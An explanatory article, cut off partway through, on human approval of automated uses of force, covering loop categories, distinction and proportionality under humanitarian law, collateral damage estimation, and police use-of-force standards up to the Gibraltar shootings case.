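# Human approval of legality and proportionality judgements in automated uses of force, and its cost in speed

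## What it means for a human to approve an automated use of force

Some weapons can now find a target, track it and fire on it with little or no human help. Human approval means that a person judges whether the force is lawful before the weapon applies it. Governments, military lawyers and campaign groups have argued for more than a decade over when the law requires that judgement and who must make it. They also argue over how much delay it justifies, since these weapons are usually adopted for their speed.

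The War Zone's *Centurion's Roaring Whips Of Exploding Shells Are Still Engaging Rockets* describes a 20 mm gun, nicknamed Centurion, that the US military kept near its embassy in Baghdad for a decade and a half to hit rockets and mortar bombs in flight. The gun stood in the Green Zone, the fortified district that holds Iraq's government buildings and foreign embassies. Soldiers call the sensors, alarms and gun together C-RAM, for counter-rocket, artillery and mortar. Suppose the radar picks up something small and fast coming in over the city at night, and there is an apartment block behind it along the line of fire. The operator has a few seconds to decide whether to fire.

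Attacks of this kind still happen. On the evening of 21 July 2026, air defences at the US consulate in Erbil, in northern Iraq, shot down four drones, according to a security source cited in Xinhua's *4 drones shot down near U.S. consulate in Iraq's Erbil* (2026). In October, Mahmoud (2026), in *Loud bang as drone is intercepted in Baghdad*, reported that an unidentified drone had been shot down near the Green Zone.

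The operator has to know whether the object is a lawful target. This is easy to judge for an enemy rocket. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, counts enemy missiles and other projectiles as military targets by their nature. An unidentified drone is harder to judge, and a light aircraft whose pilot has got lost is not a lawful target.

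Whether the harm to everyone else is acceptable is a separate question. Shells that miss the target can hit people or buildings elsewhere, and Raytheon, the manufacturer, noted in its slides that the standard penetrator round "could be lethal". Engineers partly addressed this danger long before the night in question by having the gun fire rounds that destroy themselves at a set distance, so that they do not hit a city block miles away. Buildings close behind the target are less protected, because the shells may reach them before bursting. Holding fire can also hurt people if the rocket lands in a street.

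The decision to use force could belong to the operator, the commander who placed the gun there with orders to use it, or the engineers whose software classes a radar track as a threat. Even when it is clear who decides, that person can have good information and still be wrong. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers with high-power scopes and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. Ramos authorised fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos took responsibility over the radio at once, and still wants people to make such decisions in close ground combat, with machines flagging contradictions in the evidence. The episode is weak support for relying on human accuracy, but fairly good support for knowing who made the decision.

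### In, on and out of the loop

These weapons are usually classified by what a person can do at the moment of force. With a human *in the loop*, the machine cannot apply force until a person approves that particular use. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody approves the machine's actions or can stop them once it is switched on. In the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, Brian Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, credits the scheme to the advocacy group Human Rights Watch.

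The Phalanx, the naval gun from which Raytheon developed the land version, can operate with a human in the loop or on the loop. The US Navy has had it since 1980. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a person normally controls it directly, which puts a human in the loop. When more missiles arrive than a person can track, the operator can switch on an automatic mode, and a crew that keeps watching, ready to switch it off, is then on the loop. A landmine leaves the human out of the loop, because someone lays it and leaves, and whoever or whatever comes along sets it off.

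The "loop" labels describe modes of operation better than they describe machines. Raytheon advertised its land-based gun for "man-in-the-loop, autonomous or integrated operation", and Cox notes that a C-RAM gun can run in any of the three modes, as the operator prefers. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote US policy on the subject, would drop the labels because they suggest a continuous supervision that even ordinary guided missiles never had. That objection is reasonable for speeches in which "the loop" could mean anything from a trigger to a chain of command, but the labels are clear enough when they refer to one particular use of force.

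The requirement that a human "can stop it" is vague. In JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, Elliot Winter, a law lecturer at Newcastle University, reports a survey of what experts mean by human intervention. Some require only the ability to cancel or suspend an attack, others require "sufficient time for deliberation", and the strictest require direct control at all times. An operator with two seconds to press a button is on the loop by the loosest of these standards, but probably not by the others.

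An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) treats this as the predominant view, with variations used by the US Department of Defense, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what the term means. Both can be right, because the official definitions are similar but cover a good deal of old, mundane equipment that few people picture when they hear the term. One example already in use is the active protection system, which a vehicle carries to shoot down incoming projectiles and which need not contain any artificial intelligence.

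In the ICRC's account, *activation* is the moment after which the system needs no further human act in order to strike. A *target profile* is the sensor pattern that triggers the strike, such as a shape, a heat signature or a radar return. A weapon with a human on the loop therefore still counts as autonomous, because it can fire without that person doing anything. A missile that steers itself towards a target somebody has chosen does not count, even if its guidance is sophisticated.

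In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected a counter-drone system called Bullfrog, which detects and tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them. Winter offers it as an example of autonomous weapons in the field. Whether it qualifies depends on whether a person still has to fire, because detecting, tracking and aiming are not enough to make a weapon autonomous.

*Decision-support systems* are a separate category of software that proposes or ranks targets, or estimates harm, for a person who then decides. The American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which links operators to sensor feeds and algorithms. A Palantir executive has called it "instrumental" to the US war effort in Iran. Maven is not a weapon, and a human formally remains in the loop for every strike it informs. But that person may see the situation largely as the software presents it, so the system can differ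 less from an autonomous weapon in practice than it does formally.

### What the person approves

"A human approved it" can describe at least four different acts. The table orders them by how much the person knows, from most to least.

| What the person approves | Example | What the person cannot yet know |
|---|---|---|
| A strike | The operator fires at one rocket on the screen | Whether the identification is correct |
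| A target list | A commander approves attacks on particular ships that staff have identified | Who will be near each ship when the weapon arrives |
| A type of target | A commander clears an aircraft to attack any enemy bomber it finds | Which objects will match, and where |
| The activation of a system | The operator switches the gun to automatic | What will set it off, when, and how many times |

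The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular flotilla of enemy vessels is such a group, but a particular model of tank is not. An officer who approves attacks on the flotilla has chosen the targets, even if the missiles guide themselves to the vessels. If the officer instead approves attacks on a model of tank, they have approved a description, and sensors will determine which objects fit it.

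Activating a system usually also means approving a type of target, for a particular place and period. The ICRC objects that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. In its view, the user must therefore judge, before switching the system on, every strike it might make anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active. This is much harder than judging one rocket, and the ICRC thinks it is possible only under strict limits on targets and surroundings.

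If the Baghdad gun hit the apartment block, an official could truthfully say that a human had approved the engagement, whether the operator had studied the track and fired or had switched on the automatic mode an hour earlier and gone on to other work. To judge how much the approval meant, we need to know which of these the operator did and what the operator could see at the time.

### Two bodies of law

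International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how the parties to an armed conflict fight. Its treaty definition of an attack includes acts of violence against the adversary in defence as well as offence, so using a gun to shoot down an enemy drone in wartime counts as an attack. The ICRC stresses that commanders and combatants must themselves determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or execute are lawful, and cannot hand that determination to a machine. One of the rules they must apply is proportionality, which requires them to weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

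Law enforcement rules are the human rights and domestic rules on force that bind police, and soldiers when they do police work. They apply, for example, to a guard who brings down a hobbyist's stray drone over an embassy in a city at peace. Their proportionality rule compares the harm with the threat and the lawful aim, and is easily confused with the different rule of the same name in the law of armed conflict. Law enforcement rules remain relevant in war, since troops may also have to keep order. The ICRC treats law enforcement during armed conflict as a separate matter and leaves it out of its analysis of autonomous weapons, so the conclusions of that analysis do not automatically apply to policing.

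### Two rival phrases

Most of the diplomatic argument has centred on two expressions. Article 36, a civil society organisation, introduced "meaningful human control" in 2013, and by the following year it was a central theme of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of its Directive 3000.09. Neither has an agreed definition. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, note that meaningful human control has no universally accepted meaning and is not part of existing international humanitarian law. The American directive's glossary does not define appropriate levels of human judgment.

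Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and looked closely at four that had been involved in disasters. They propose that operators have meaningful control only if they understand how the system picks targets, understand the situation well enough, and can question the system's proposals. Operators should also be able to abort. Bode and Watts argue that, by this standard, control over air defences has already become meaningless in some situations, because the systems work too fast and the tasks are too complex for anyone to deliberate.

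Horowitz reads the American phrase as requiring somebody to make an informed decision before force is used and to remain accountable for it. That decision can come well before the shot. In one of his examples, a commander authorises force and an operator launches a missile, which then finds its own target and cannot be recalled. Horowitz holds that both the commander and the operator exercise human judgement. The US government has opposed the phrase "meaningful human control", arguing that it implies a degree of supervision that many existing precision weapons do not meet. Cox finds the phrase imprecise for another reason. A C-RAM gun in automatic mode applies the judgement of the engineers who programmed it, so in Cox's view humans have still made the targeting decision.

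The standards of human judgement and human control give different answers about the gun in its automatic mode. Horowitz is satisfied because a commander authorised the defence and an operator switched it on. Bode and Watts would ask whether that operator could have questioned the particular shot. The engineers in Cox's argument could not have questioned it, because they never saw the apartment block. The chair of the Geneva expert group has since combined the two terms as "context-appropriate human judgement and control", in a report of April 2026 that does not specify how much of either is enough.

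### Time on both sides of the decision

Approval takes time, and the delay can lead to deaths whichever way the decision goes. The *decision window* runs from the detection of a possible target to the last moment at which acting still helps. For a rocket already in the air, it is short. The War Zone reported that during one attack on the Green Zone, rockets killed a child outside its walls and wounded other civilians. Pentagon testers, in *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, judged the system's sensing, warning and interception "very effective in reducing casualties" in its early service. An operator who spends the window checking may lose the chance to intercept the rocket.

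The cases Bode and Watts examine include three airliners that air defence crews shot down: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. People were operating the air defence systems each time. Ten more seconds of checking might save the passengers of an aircraft that a crew has mistaken for a threat, but if the target is a rocket, people on the ground could die because of the delay. The operator has to choose before knowing which it is.

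## Lawful targets and proportionality in armed conflict

The operator of the Baghdad gun had to identify what was coming in, then judge whether shooting at it would do too much harm to the people in the apartment block behind. International humanitarian law requires the two judgements in that order. It forbids an attack on anything that is not a lawful target, however little damage the attack would do. The attacker weighs civilian harm against military gain only after establishing that the target is lawful.

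Most of the wording comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never ratified it. But according to Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, the ICRC's study of customary law found that the proportionality rule applies in all armed conflicts, whether or not a state has joined the treaty. Gisel, a legal adviser at the ICRC, was reporting on a 2016 meeting of about twenty military, academic and government experts, who spoke on condition of anonymity and disagreed on many points.

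### Which objects are lawful targets

Under Article 52 of the Protocol, an object is a *military objective* only if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". All other objects are civilian objects, which nobody may attack.

An object can contribute to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Tanks, warships and military radars do so by nature. The ICRC's examples for the other criteria are a hill (location), a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross (purpose) and a hotel where troops are staying temporarily (use). The hotel becomes a civilian object again when the troops leave. A civilian truck that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers to the front also becomes a civilian object again as soon as it stops carrying them.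 An identical truck on the same road may be carrying people fleeing the fighting.

Rockets are an easy case for an automatic gun because they remain lawful targets from launch to impact. To recognise a borrowed truck or a bridge as a target, someone has to know how the truck is being used or what the enemy intends to do with the bridge. If there is doubt about a building that normally serves civilians, such as a house or a school, the Protocol requires the attacker to presume that it is still civilian.

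Some objects have special protection, and in at least one case that protection is a compulsory delay. Even when an enemy medical helicopter strays over hostile territory without permission, Article 27 requires defenders who recognise it to make all reasonable efforts to order it to land, or to protect themselves in some other way, and to give the crew time to comply before attacking.

### People, and how fast their status changes

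Members of the enemy's armed forces, apart from medics and chaplains, are lawful targets even when they are not fighting. Civilians are protected from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The leading judgment on these rules is *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), from the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps that besieged Sarajevo for most of 1992 to 1994. The judges defined direct participation as acts of war likely, by their nature or purpose, to cause actual harm to the enemy's troops or equipment.

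Whether an act meets that definition can depend on the person's intent. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them is a criminal whom soldiers may not target, but one who steals them to take to the other side is participating directly and is a lawful target while the act lasts. The ICTY listed clothing, activity, age and sex among the clues to a person's status, and held that nobody may attack a person when it is not reasonable, on the information available, to believe that the person is a combatant.

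A combatant can also become protected. Article 41 covers anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, because they are in the enemy's power, clearly express an intention to surrender, or are unconscious or too badly hurt to defend themselves. The protection lasts only while they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape.

Whether a soldier is a lawful target can change within seconds. A soldier aiming a rifle over a wall is a lawful target. If the soldier drops the rifle and stands up with both hands raised, shooting is forbidden. If the soldier then snatches up the rifle again, the protection ends. The whole sequence might take perhaps six seconds and involve little movement. The ICRC points out that laying down a weapon to surrender and shouldering one to fire can look much alike once a sensor has reduced them to movements.

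States do not agree on a signal for surrender. Belgium and France are among those that read a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada read it as a wish to talk. Wounded people may give no signal, or may wave their arms because they are in pain. Article 41 nevertheless protects both people the attacker recognised as out of the fight and those the attacker "should" have recognised, so an attacker who failed to look has a weak defence.

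A fighter pilot in the cockpit is a lawful target. If the pilot bails out of a stricken aircraft, Article 42 of Additional Protocol I forbids anyone to attack them during the descent. A pilot who lands in enemy-held territory must be given a chance to surrender, unless they are plainly engaged in a hostile act. Paratroopers have no such protection. The two look alike on radar or a distant camera, so an observer needs to have seen what happened to the aircraft to tell them apart.

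### The proportionality rule, phrase by phrase

Even when a target is lawful, the Protocol limits how much harm to civilians the attacker may cause in hitting it. Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) apply the same test. An attack is disproportionate if it "may be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life" or other harm to civilians and their property that "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 51(5)(b) classes disproportionate attacks as a kind of indiscriminate attack, which the Protocol prohibits. Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to refrain from launching a disproportionate one.

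*Expected* makes the rule a forecast. The attacker must estimate what the strike will do before knowing what it did.

*Incidental* harm is harm that the attacker does not aim to cause. The rule does not permit attackers to target civilians, however large the gain, and in the Galić case the ICTY rejected the idea that military necessity could ever justify doing so. Civilian deaths, civilian injuries and damage to civilian property all count, separately or together, but harm to enemy soldiers does not.

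*Military advantage* excludes political and economic gains. Most lawyers also exclude the hope that bombing will break civilian morale, and one of the experts in Gisel ruled out bringing the enemy to the negotiating table. Destroying weapons, gaining ground and disrupting an operation are military advantages. The experts also mentioned protecting one's own troops and civilians, which was the kind of advantage in the Baghdad gun case.

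The words *concrete and direct* are meant to exclude speculative advantages. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol took them to mean that the advantage must be substantial and relatively close. A British manual that Gisel quotes says the advantage must flow from the attack and be "not some pious hope" of improvement in the long run. One expert wanted to define "direct" as a single causal step between the attack and the gain. Several others thought this misunderstood how commanders plan, and that any advantage an officer could trace to the attack was enough. Fewer strikes are lawful on the stricter reading. The treaty does not settle which reading is correct, and Gisel records that the negotiators in the 1970s had no shared understanding of the words.

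Both the military advantage and the civilian harm expected from an attack can be uncertain. Suppose there is a 50 per cent likelihood that an enemy commander will be in a building when the bomb lands. In Gisel, some experts held that this possibility adds to the advantage, but by less than the commander's confirmed presence would. They applied the same reasoning to civilians who may or may not be inside. This resembles calculating an expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability, except that a huge but extremely unlikely gain should count for nothing, whatever its expected value.

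The remaining word, *excessive*, is the hardest. It describes the harm relative to the advantage, so no number of deaths is always too many or always acceptable.

Even if an attack passes this test, Article 57 still requires the attacker to take all feasible precautions to avoid civilian harm, or at least to minimise it. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military and humanitarian ones. If a smaller bomb or a later strike would achieve the same military result with fewer civilian deaths, the attacker should choose it, even if the higher death toll would not have been excessive.

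### What a reasonable person would have foreseen

The ICTY set the standard for judging such decisions afterwards. A court must ask whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making sensible use of the information available to the attacker, could have foreseen excessive civilian casualties. Military lawyers usually call this the "reasonable commander" standard, although the judges wrote "person".

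The standard applies a reasonable person's judgement to the information that the actual commander had or could reasonably have had. An officer who honestly believed that destroying a parked lorry justified killing forty civilians would therefore not be excused by that belief. The tribunal's summary of the case, the ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), stresses that the rule concerns the damage and advantage the attacker expected, not those that actually followed.

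The judges applied this to the shelling of a football tournament in Dobrinja, a district of Sarajevo. About 200 people were there, many of them children. Half of the victims turned out to be soldiers, but the majority of the judges still found the shelling unlawful, because anyone firing on that crowd would clearly have expected excessive harm to civilians.

The number of dead therefore cannot prove an attack lawful or unlawful. A strike that kills a family may have been lawful if nobody could reasonably have known they were there, and a reckless strike is unlawful even if it hits nobody. But commanders cannot protect themselves by staying ignorant. None of the experts in Gisel disputed that a commander must actively seek out reasonably available information.

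How much information is available depends on time. The same experts accepted that a staff planning a strike for weeks can foresee more than troops under fire can, and the law expects less of the troops. A short decision window therefore lowers the standard of knowledge a court will expect of the person who fires, but it does not make the strike less dangerous for anyone in the building.

### One strike or the whole attack

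The advantage of a strike depends heavily on what else the attacker is doing. In 1944 the Allies bombed bridges, fuel dumps and airfields around the Pas de Calais, mainly to persuade the Germans that the invasion would land there instead of in Normandy. Each raid brought only a small gain by itself, but the raids were very valuable as part of a deception that covered the landings.

When they ratified the Protocol, several states, including Britain, France and Germany, declared that they would measure military advantage by the attack "as a whole", not by isolated parts of it. They did not define how big an attack can be. One author whom Gisel cites would count the advantage of the entire campaign. In the Galić case, however, the prosecution asked the judges to assess each shelling and sniping incident separately, and they did so for at least the incident at the football tournament. The 1998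 statute of the International Criminal Court has the word "overall" before "military advantage", but the ICRC has maintained that this did not change existing law.

Suppose an attacker plans to destroy ten air-defence radars and expects each strike to kill two civilians. Losing one radar would barely weaken the enemy's defences, so if the planner judges each strike alone, two deaths may look excessive every time. Losing all ten would open the enemy's airspace to the attacker's aircraft. If the planner credits each strike with a share of that larger gain, the same two deaths may look acceptable. But the whole attack would also kill twenty civilians, and it is unfair to count the advantage of the whole attack but the deaths from only one strike. Several of Gisel's experts similarly said that a broad approach to advantage makes a broad approach to harm all the more justified.

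The experts agreed that an attack must be a finite operation, because if winning the war counted as the advantage of every strike, it would outweigh almost any civilian harm. This limit seems right, and it rules out the loosest form of the campaign-wide view. The ICRC applies the same limit to autonomous weapons that strike several times. Strikes on radars may be assessed together if they help disable one air-defence network, but unconnected strikes must each be proportionate.

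### Harm that arrives later

Participants in the meeting that Gisel describes also considered an enemy command post in a crowded city centre. Bombing it would kill too many people. A power station on the outskirts supplies electricity to the command post and to homes, hospitals and a water-treatment plant. Destroying the station would disable the command post with few immediate deaths.

The experts generally agreed that the attacker must count the effects on the hospital and the drinking water, because people may die as a result. They disagreed about heating, which some thought relevant where residents might freeze. One expert would not count the loss of air conditioning, even in a very hot country, or the loss of access to social networks.

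Foreseeing such harm is difficult even for people who want to do it properly. A commander may know that the hospital has generators and a week's fuel, but not whether more fuel will get through. The expert who raised this example did not know how to put a figure on the harm but thought it had to count anyway. In a more extreme example, sinking ships in the Strait of Hormuz raises the price of oil, poor importing countries cut their bread subsidies, and people die of malnutrition. The expert who described this thought it too remote for a commander to consider.

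The harm that armies can foresee changes as they learn from experience. Power cuts during the Gulf War of 1990–1991 affected civilians in ways that planners had not fully predicted, and nobody can now call such effects hypothetical. In 2003 the American-led coalition attacked switching stations in Iraq instead of power stations, because switching stations are easier to repair. One expert suspected that the coalition did this as a matter of policy, not out of a sense of legal duty. In the ICRC's view, indirect harm counts in judging proportionality however late or far away it occurs, provided that the attack causes it and the attacker could reasonably foresee it.

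### How armed forces estimate harm

Armed forces do much of this work with a procedure called *collateral damage estimation*. In outline, analysts choose a weapon and an aiming point, mark the area that blast and fragments would reach, and identify the buildings inside it. They then use surveillance or tables of population density to estimate how many people are likely to be there. If the number is too high, they try a smaller warhead, a different fuse or another time of day, and estimate again.

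Some forces have added a casualty threshold. The American version was the *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*, the number of expected civilian deaths above which an officer had to refer the strike to a higher commander. It could be as low as zero, and was reportedly thirty for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018.

A threshold of this kind determines who may approve a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. Killing five civilians to destroy a single rifle would be excessive even with a threshold of thirty, and killing thirty-one might be lawful if the target mattered enough. There is a sensible case for referring the more harmful strikes upwards because, as Gisel's experts observed, a commander of the whole theatre of war may have better information about what the target is worth. But referral delays the decision while the request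 goes up and the answer comes back.

An officer who sees an estimate of 28 and a limit of 30 may wrongly feel that somebody has already done the weighing. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, treats casualty thresholds, blast-radius calculations and risk matrices as part of a long trend of turning legal judgements into numbers, and warns that humanitarian concerns are lost in the process. Dorsey's main worry is that software will speed this up. The warning is fair, but estimates also force planners to look for civilians they might otherwise have ignored, and it is hard to see how anyone could apply the proportionality rule without some idea of how many people a bomb is likely to kill. The models behind these estimates often leave out secondary explosions and later effects, such as the failure of a water supply. Some of Gisel's experts cautioned that a precise-looking estimate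 does not justify ignoring harm that nobody can estimate precisely.

### One launcher in three places

This example applies the steps just described to invented numbers. An enemy crew is reloading a rocket launcher, which is a military objective by nature. An aircraft can hit it with a bomb that has an 80 per cent chance of destroying it. The launcher may be in one of three places.

If the target is in an empty field, the expected number of civilian deaths is zero. If it is beside a flat where two people are at home and each has a 50 per cent chance of being killed, the expected number is 2 × 0.5 = 1. If it is beside a clinic, each of the twenty people in the front rooms has a 10 per cent chance of being killed by the blast, which gives 20 × 0.1 = 2. Four patients at the back are out of reach of the blast but on breathing machines. There is a 25 per cent chance that the strike cuts the power,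 the backup fails and all four die, which adds 4 × 0.25 = 1 and brings the clinic's total to 3.

| Where the launcher stands | Expected civilian deaths | Chance of destroying it | Expected deaths per launcher destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty field | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| Beside the flat | 1 | 80% | 1.25 |
| Beside the clinic | 3 | 80% | 3.75 |

The table is all arithmetic, and better information would improve it. It also ranks the strikes, because the advantage is the same in all three places while the harm rises. A commander who refuses to strike beside the flat should therefore not agree to strike beside the clinic. The proportionality rule does not prohibit the strike in the field.

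Neither the table nor the Protocol gives the number of civilian deaths that would be acceptable for each launcher destroyed. A commander who would accept at most one must refuse both the flat and the clinic. One who would accept two can strike beside the flat, and one who would accept five can strike in all three places. Gisel quotes a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the ICTY's prosecutor, which described the difficulty as a comparison "between unlike quantities and values". He also quotes an admission in an Israeli military manual that there is no set formula.

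Counting the soldiers' lives that destroying the launcher would save does not solve this problem. If its next salvo would kill two soldiers on average, an 80 per cent chance of preventing it would save an average of 1.6. That is more than the one civilian expected to die in the flat and fewer than the three at the clinic, but no rule makes a soldier's life equal to a civilian's for this purpose, or fixes any other ratio. The count also leaves out later salvos and whatever the crew's own army hopes to achieve with them.

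The conversion also gives odd results when the attacker's own base is well defended. If a gun like the one in Baghdad protects the soldiers and cuts the expected deaths from the salvo to 0.4, the value of the strike drops to 0.32 of a life. The attacker then seems to lose much of the right to hit the launcher because it defended its base well. The experts in Gisel considered nearly the same case. They accepted that a defence system might reduce the advantage somewhat, but thought it would seldom make the attack unlawful, partly because a rule that counted defences against the attacker would discourage armies from protecting people.

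Military advantage and civilian harm come closest to being measured in the same unit when the gun fires at an incoming rocket. If the rocket is falling towards a busy street and the shells may hit an apartment block, civilian lives are on both sides of the comparison. Even then, the operator is comparing people the enemy would kill with people the operator would kill, and many people would not give their deaths equal weight.

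The rule is still useful. According to the 1987 commentary, some cases leave no room for doubt, and the interests of civilians should prevail where there is reason to hesitate. Levelling the clinic to hit one soldier would be excessive on any view. In less clear cases, reasonable commanders will judge the same facts differently, and more than one answer will often satisfy the Galić standard. Before a machine can apply the rule, someone must choose a number that states have never agreed on.

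The duty to take precautions may make the choice easier. Suppose a smaller bomb has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the launcher and reduces the risk of death for each resident of the flat to 10 per cent. Expected deaths fall from 1 to 0.2. If the smaller bomb is available and the lower chance of success is tolerable, the commander should use it and need not decide whether one death would have been excessive.

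### When the facts change before impact

A sound judgement can go out of date while the weapon is on its way. Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target "is not a military one", that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage anticipated.

Suppose the commander approves the strike while the launcher is in the field and the aircraft is six minutes away. After four minutes, the crew drives off and parks beside the clinic. The launcher is still a lawful target, and the approval was correct when the commander gave it. But the expected deaths have risen from zero to three, and if that is excessive, the strike must not go ahead. An approval can also become outdated within seconds, as when a soldier surrenders after the order to fire.

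Article 57(2)(b) does not name the person who must call off the attack. The duties in Article 57(2)(a) fall on "those who plan or decide", and Switzerland and Austria declared that junior commanders could not be expected to carry all of them, though Switzerland withdrew its reservation in 2005. Article 57(2)(b) is not limited to those who plan or decide, so it is natural to apply it to the pilot or gun crew, who may be the only people able to see that something has changed.

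The ICRC takes this continuing duty to mean that instructions given before an attack are never a sufficient precaution alone. The attacker must keep collecting information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. The attacker also cannot excuse a failure to intervene by saying that the weapon was too fast. If a slower weapon was feasible and would have let a person stop the strike and spare civilians, the ICRC holds that the rules on precautions may require its use.

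## Proportionality in law enforcement

Under law enforcement rules, police may use force against someone only because of what that person is doing or is about to do, not because they belong to a group. Police who find a wanted murderer asleep must therefore make an arrest, whereas an army may bomb a rocket launcher's crew while they sleep, because members of the enemy's forces are lawful targets at any hour. When police weigh harm against the threat, they must count harm to the person they use force against as well as to anyone else nearby. The proportionality rule for military attacks leaves out harm to enemy soldiers.

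### The written rules

The most detailed international standards are in the *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms*, which a UN congress on crime adopted in Havana in 1990. They are not a treaty, but the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life* reports wide agreement that many of their key rules are binding international law.

Principle 4 requires police to try non-violent means first, as far as possible. When force is unavoidable, Principle 5 requires them to "act in proportion to the seriousness of the offence and the legitimate objective", keep injury to a minimum and get medical help to anyone they hurt.

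Principle 9 sets a stricter standard for firearms. Officers may shoot at a person in self-defence or to defend others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. They may also shoot to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to stop someone who presents such a danger from resisting arrest or escaping. In each case, they may shoot only if less extreme means are insufficient. Shooting to kill is lawful only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

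Principle 10 requires officers to identify themselves and warn that they are about to shoot, "with sufficient time for the warning to be observed". They may skip the warning if it would put them at undue risk, endanger somebody else, or clearly be pointless. The exception for risk to officers would seldom apply to a police robot, because no officer has to stand in front of the suspect. The robot would therefore have to warn and wait in some situations where an officer in danger could lawfully fire at once.

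The main binding treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits "arbitrary" killing. The UN Human Rights Committee, the treaty's expert body, explained in paragraph 12 of its *General comment No. 36* (2018) that a killing can be arbitrary even when national law allows it, for instance because it was unnecessary or disproportionate. The committee calls potentially lethal force an extreme measure, which police may use only when strictly necessary to protect life or prevent serious injury from an imminent threat. They may not use it to stop an escaping prisoner who poses no serious and imminent danger to anyone.

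### Necessity, proportionality and precaution

These texts combine several tests. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor whom the UN had appointed to monitor unlawful killings, separated them in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2014). He compared necessity to a ladder. The officer starts at the bottom, with persuasion and warnings, and climbs only as far as the situation requires. The threat must also be immediate, which he took to mean "a matter of seconds, not hours".

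Proportionality limits how much force an officer may use, even if more force is the only way to succeed. Suppose a thief is running off with a stolen phone and the only officer present is too slow to catch up. Shooting may be the only way to stop the thief, and therefore necessary for the arrest, but it is still unlawful because the harm is far greater than anything the thief threatens. Heyns called the underlying idea the "protect life" principle, under which the state may take a life intentionally only to save another.

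A shot can also be proportionate but unnecessary. A man holding a knife to a hostage's throat threatens enough harm to justify lethal force. But if he is talking to a negotiator and has begun to lower the knife, nobody needs to shoot him yet. Whoever decides must be satisfied that the shot is both proportionate and necessary at the moment of firing, and whether it is necessary can change with what the man says next.

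Precaution is the duty to act early enough that officers never have to choose whether to use force. Heyns argued that it is often too late to rescue the situation by the time an officer is deciding whether to pull the trigger. Commanders can do much more beforehand, through training, planning, clear lines of command and medical cover. Under Principle 2, governments should also give police a range of weapons, including non-lethal ones, along with shields, vests and bullet-proof vehicles that reduce the need to use any weapon. An unarmed robot that can carry a telephone to a barricaded suspect fits the duty of precaution well.

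National laws often fall short of these requirements. Heyns considered the legislation of 146 countries and found vague rules on force in many of them. Some require police to use as "little force as necessary" but set no upper limit, which would let them shoot a fleeing thief. A police robot programmed to comply with such a law would also have no upper limit on the force it could use.

### The Gibraltar shootings

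The leading case on precaution arose from a bomb plot in Gibraltar by the Provisional IRA, which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland. By early 1988 the British, Spanish and Gibraltar authorities knew that the group was planning an attack there. The likely target was a military band and guard at a ceremony on 8 March. Soldiers from the Special Air Service (SAS), a British special forces unit, went to Gibraltar to help the police arrest the suspects.

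The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995) describes a briefing that soldiers attended at midnight between 5 and 6 March 1988. Intelligence officers expected a car bomb and three suspects who would probably be armed. The soldiers left believing that the bomb would be a "button job", which a suspect could set off by radio with one press. Their commander on the ground later testified that this made them more likely to have to shoot to kill, because they would have so little time.

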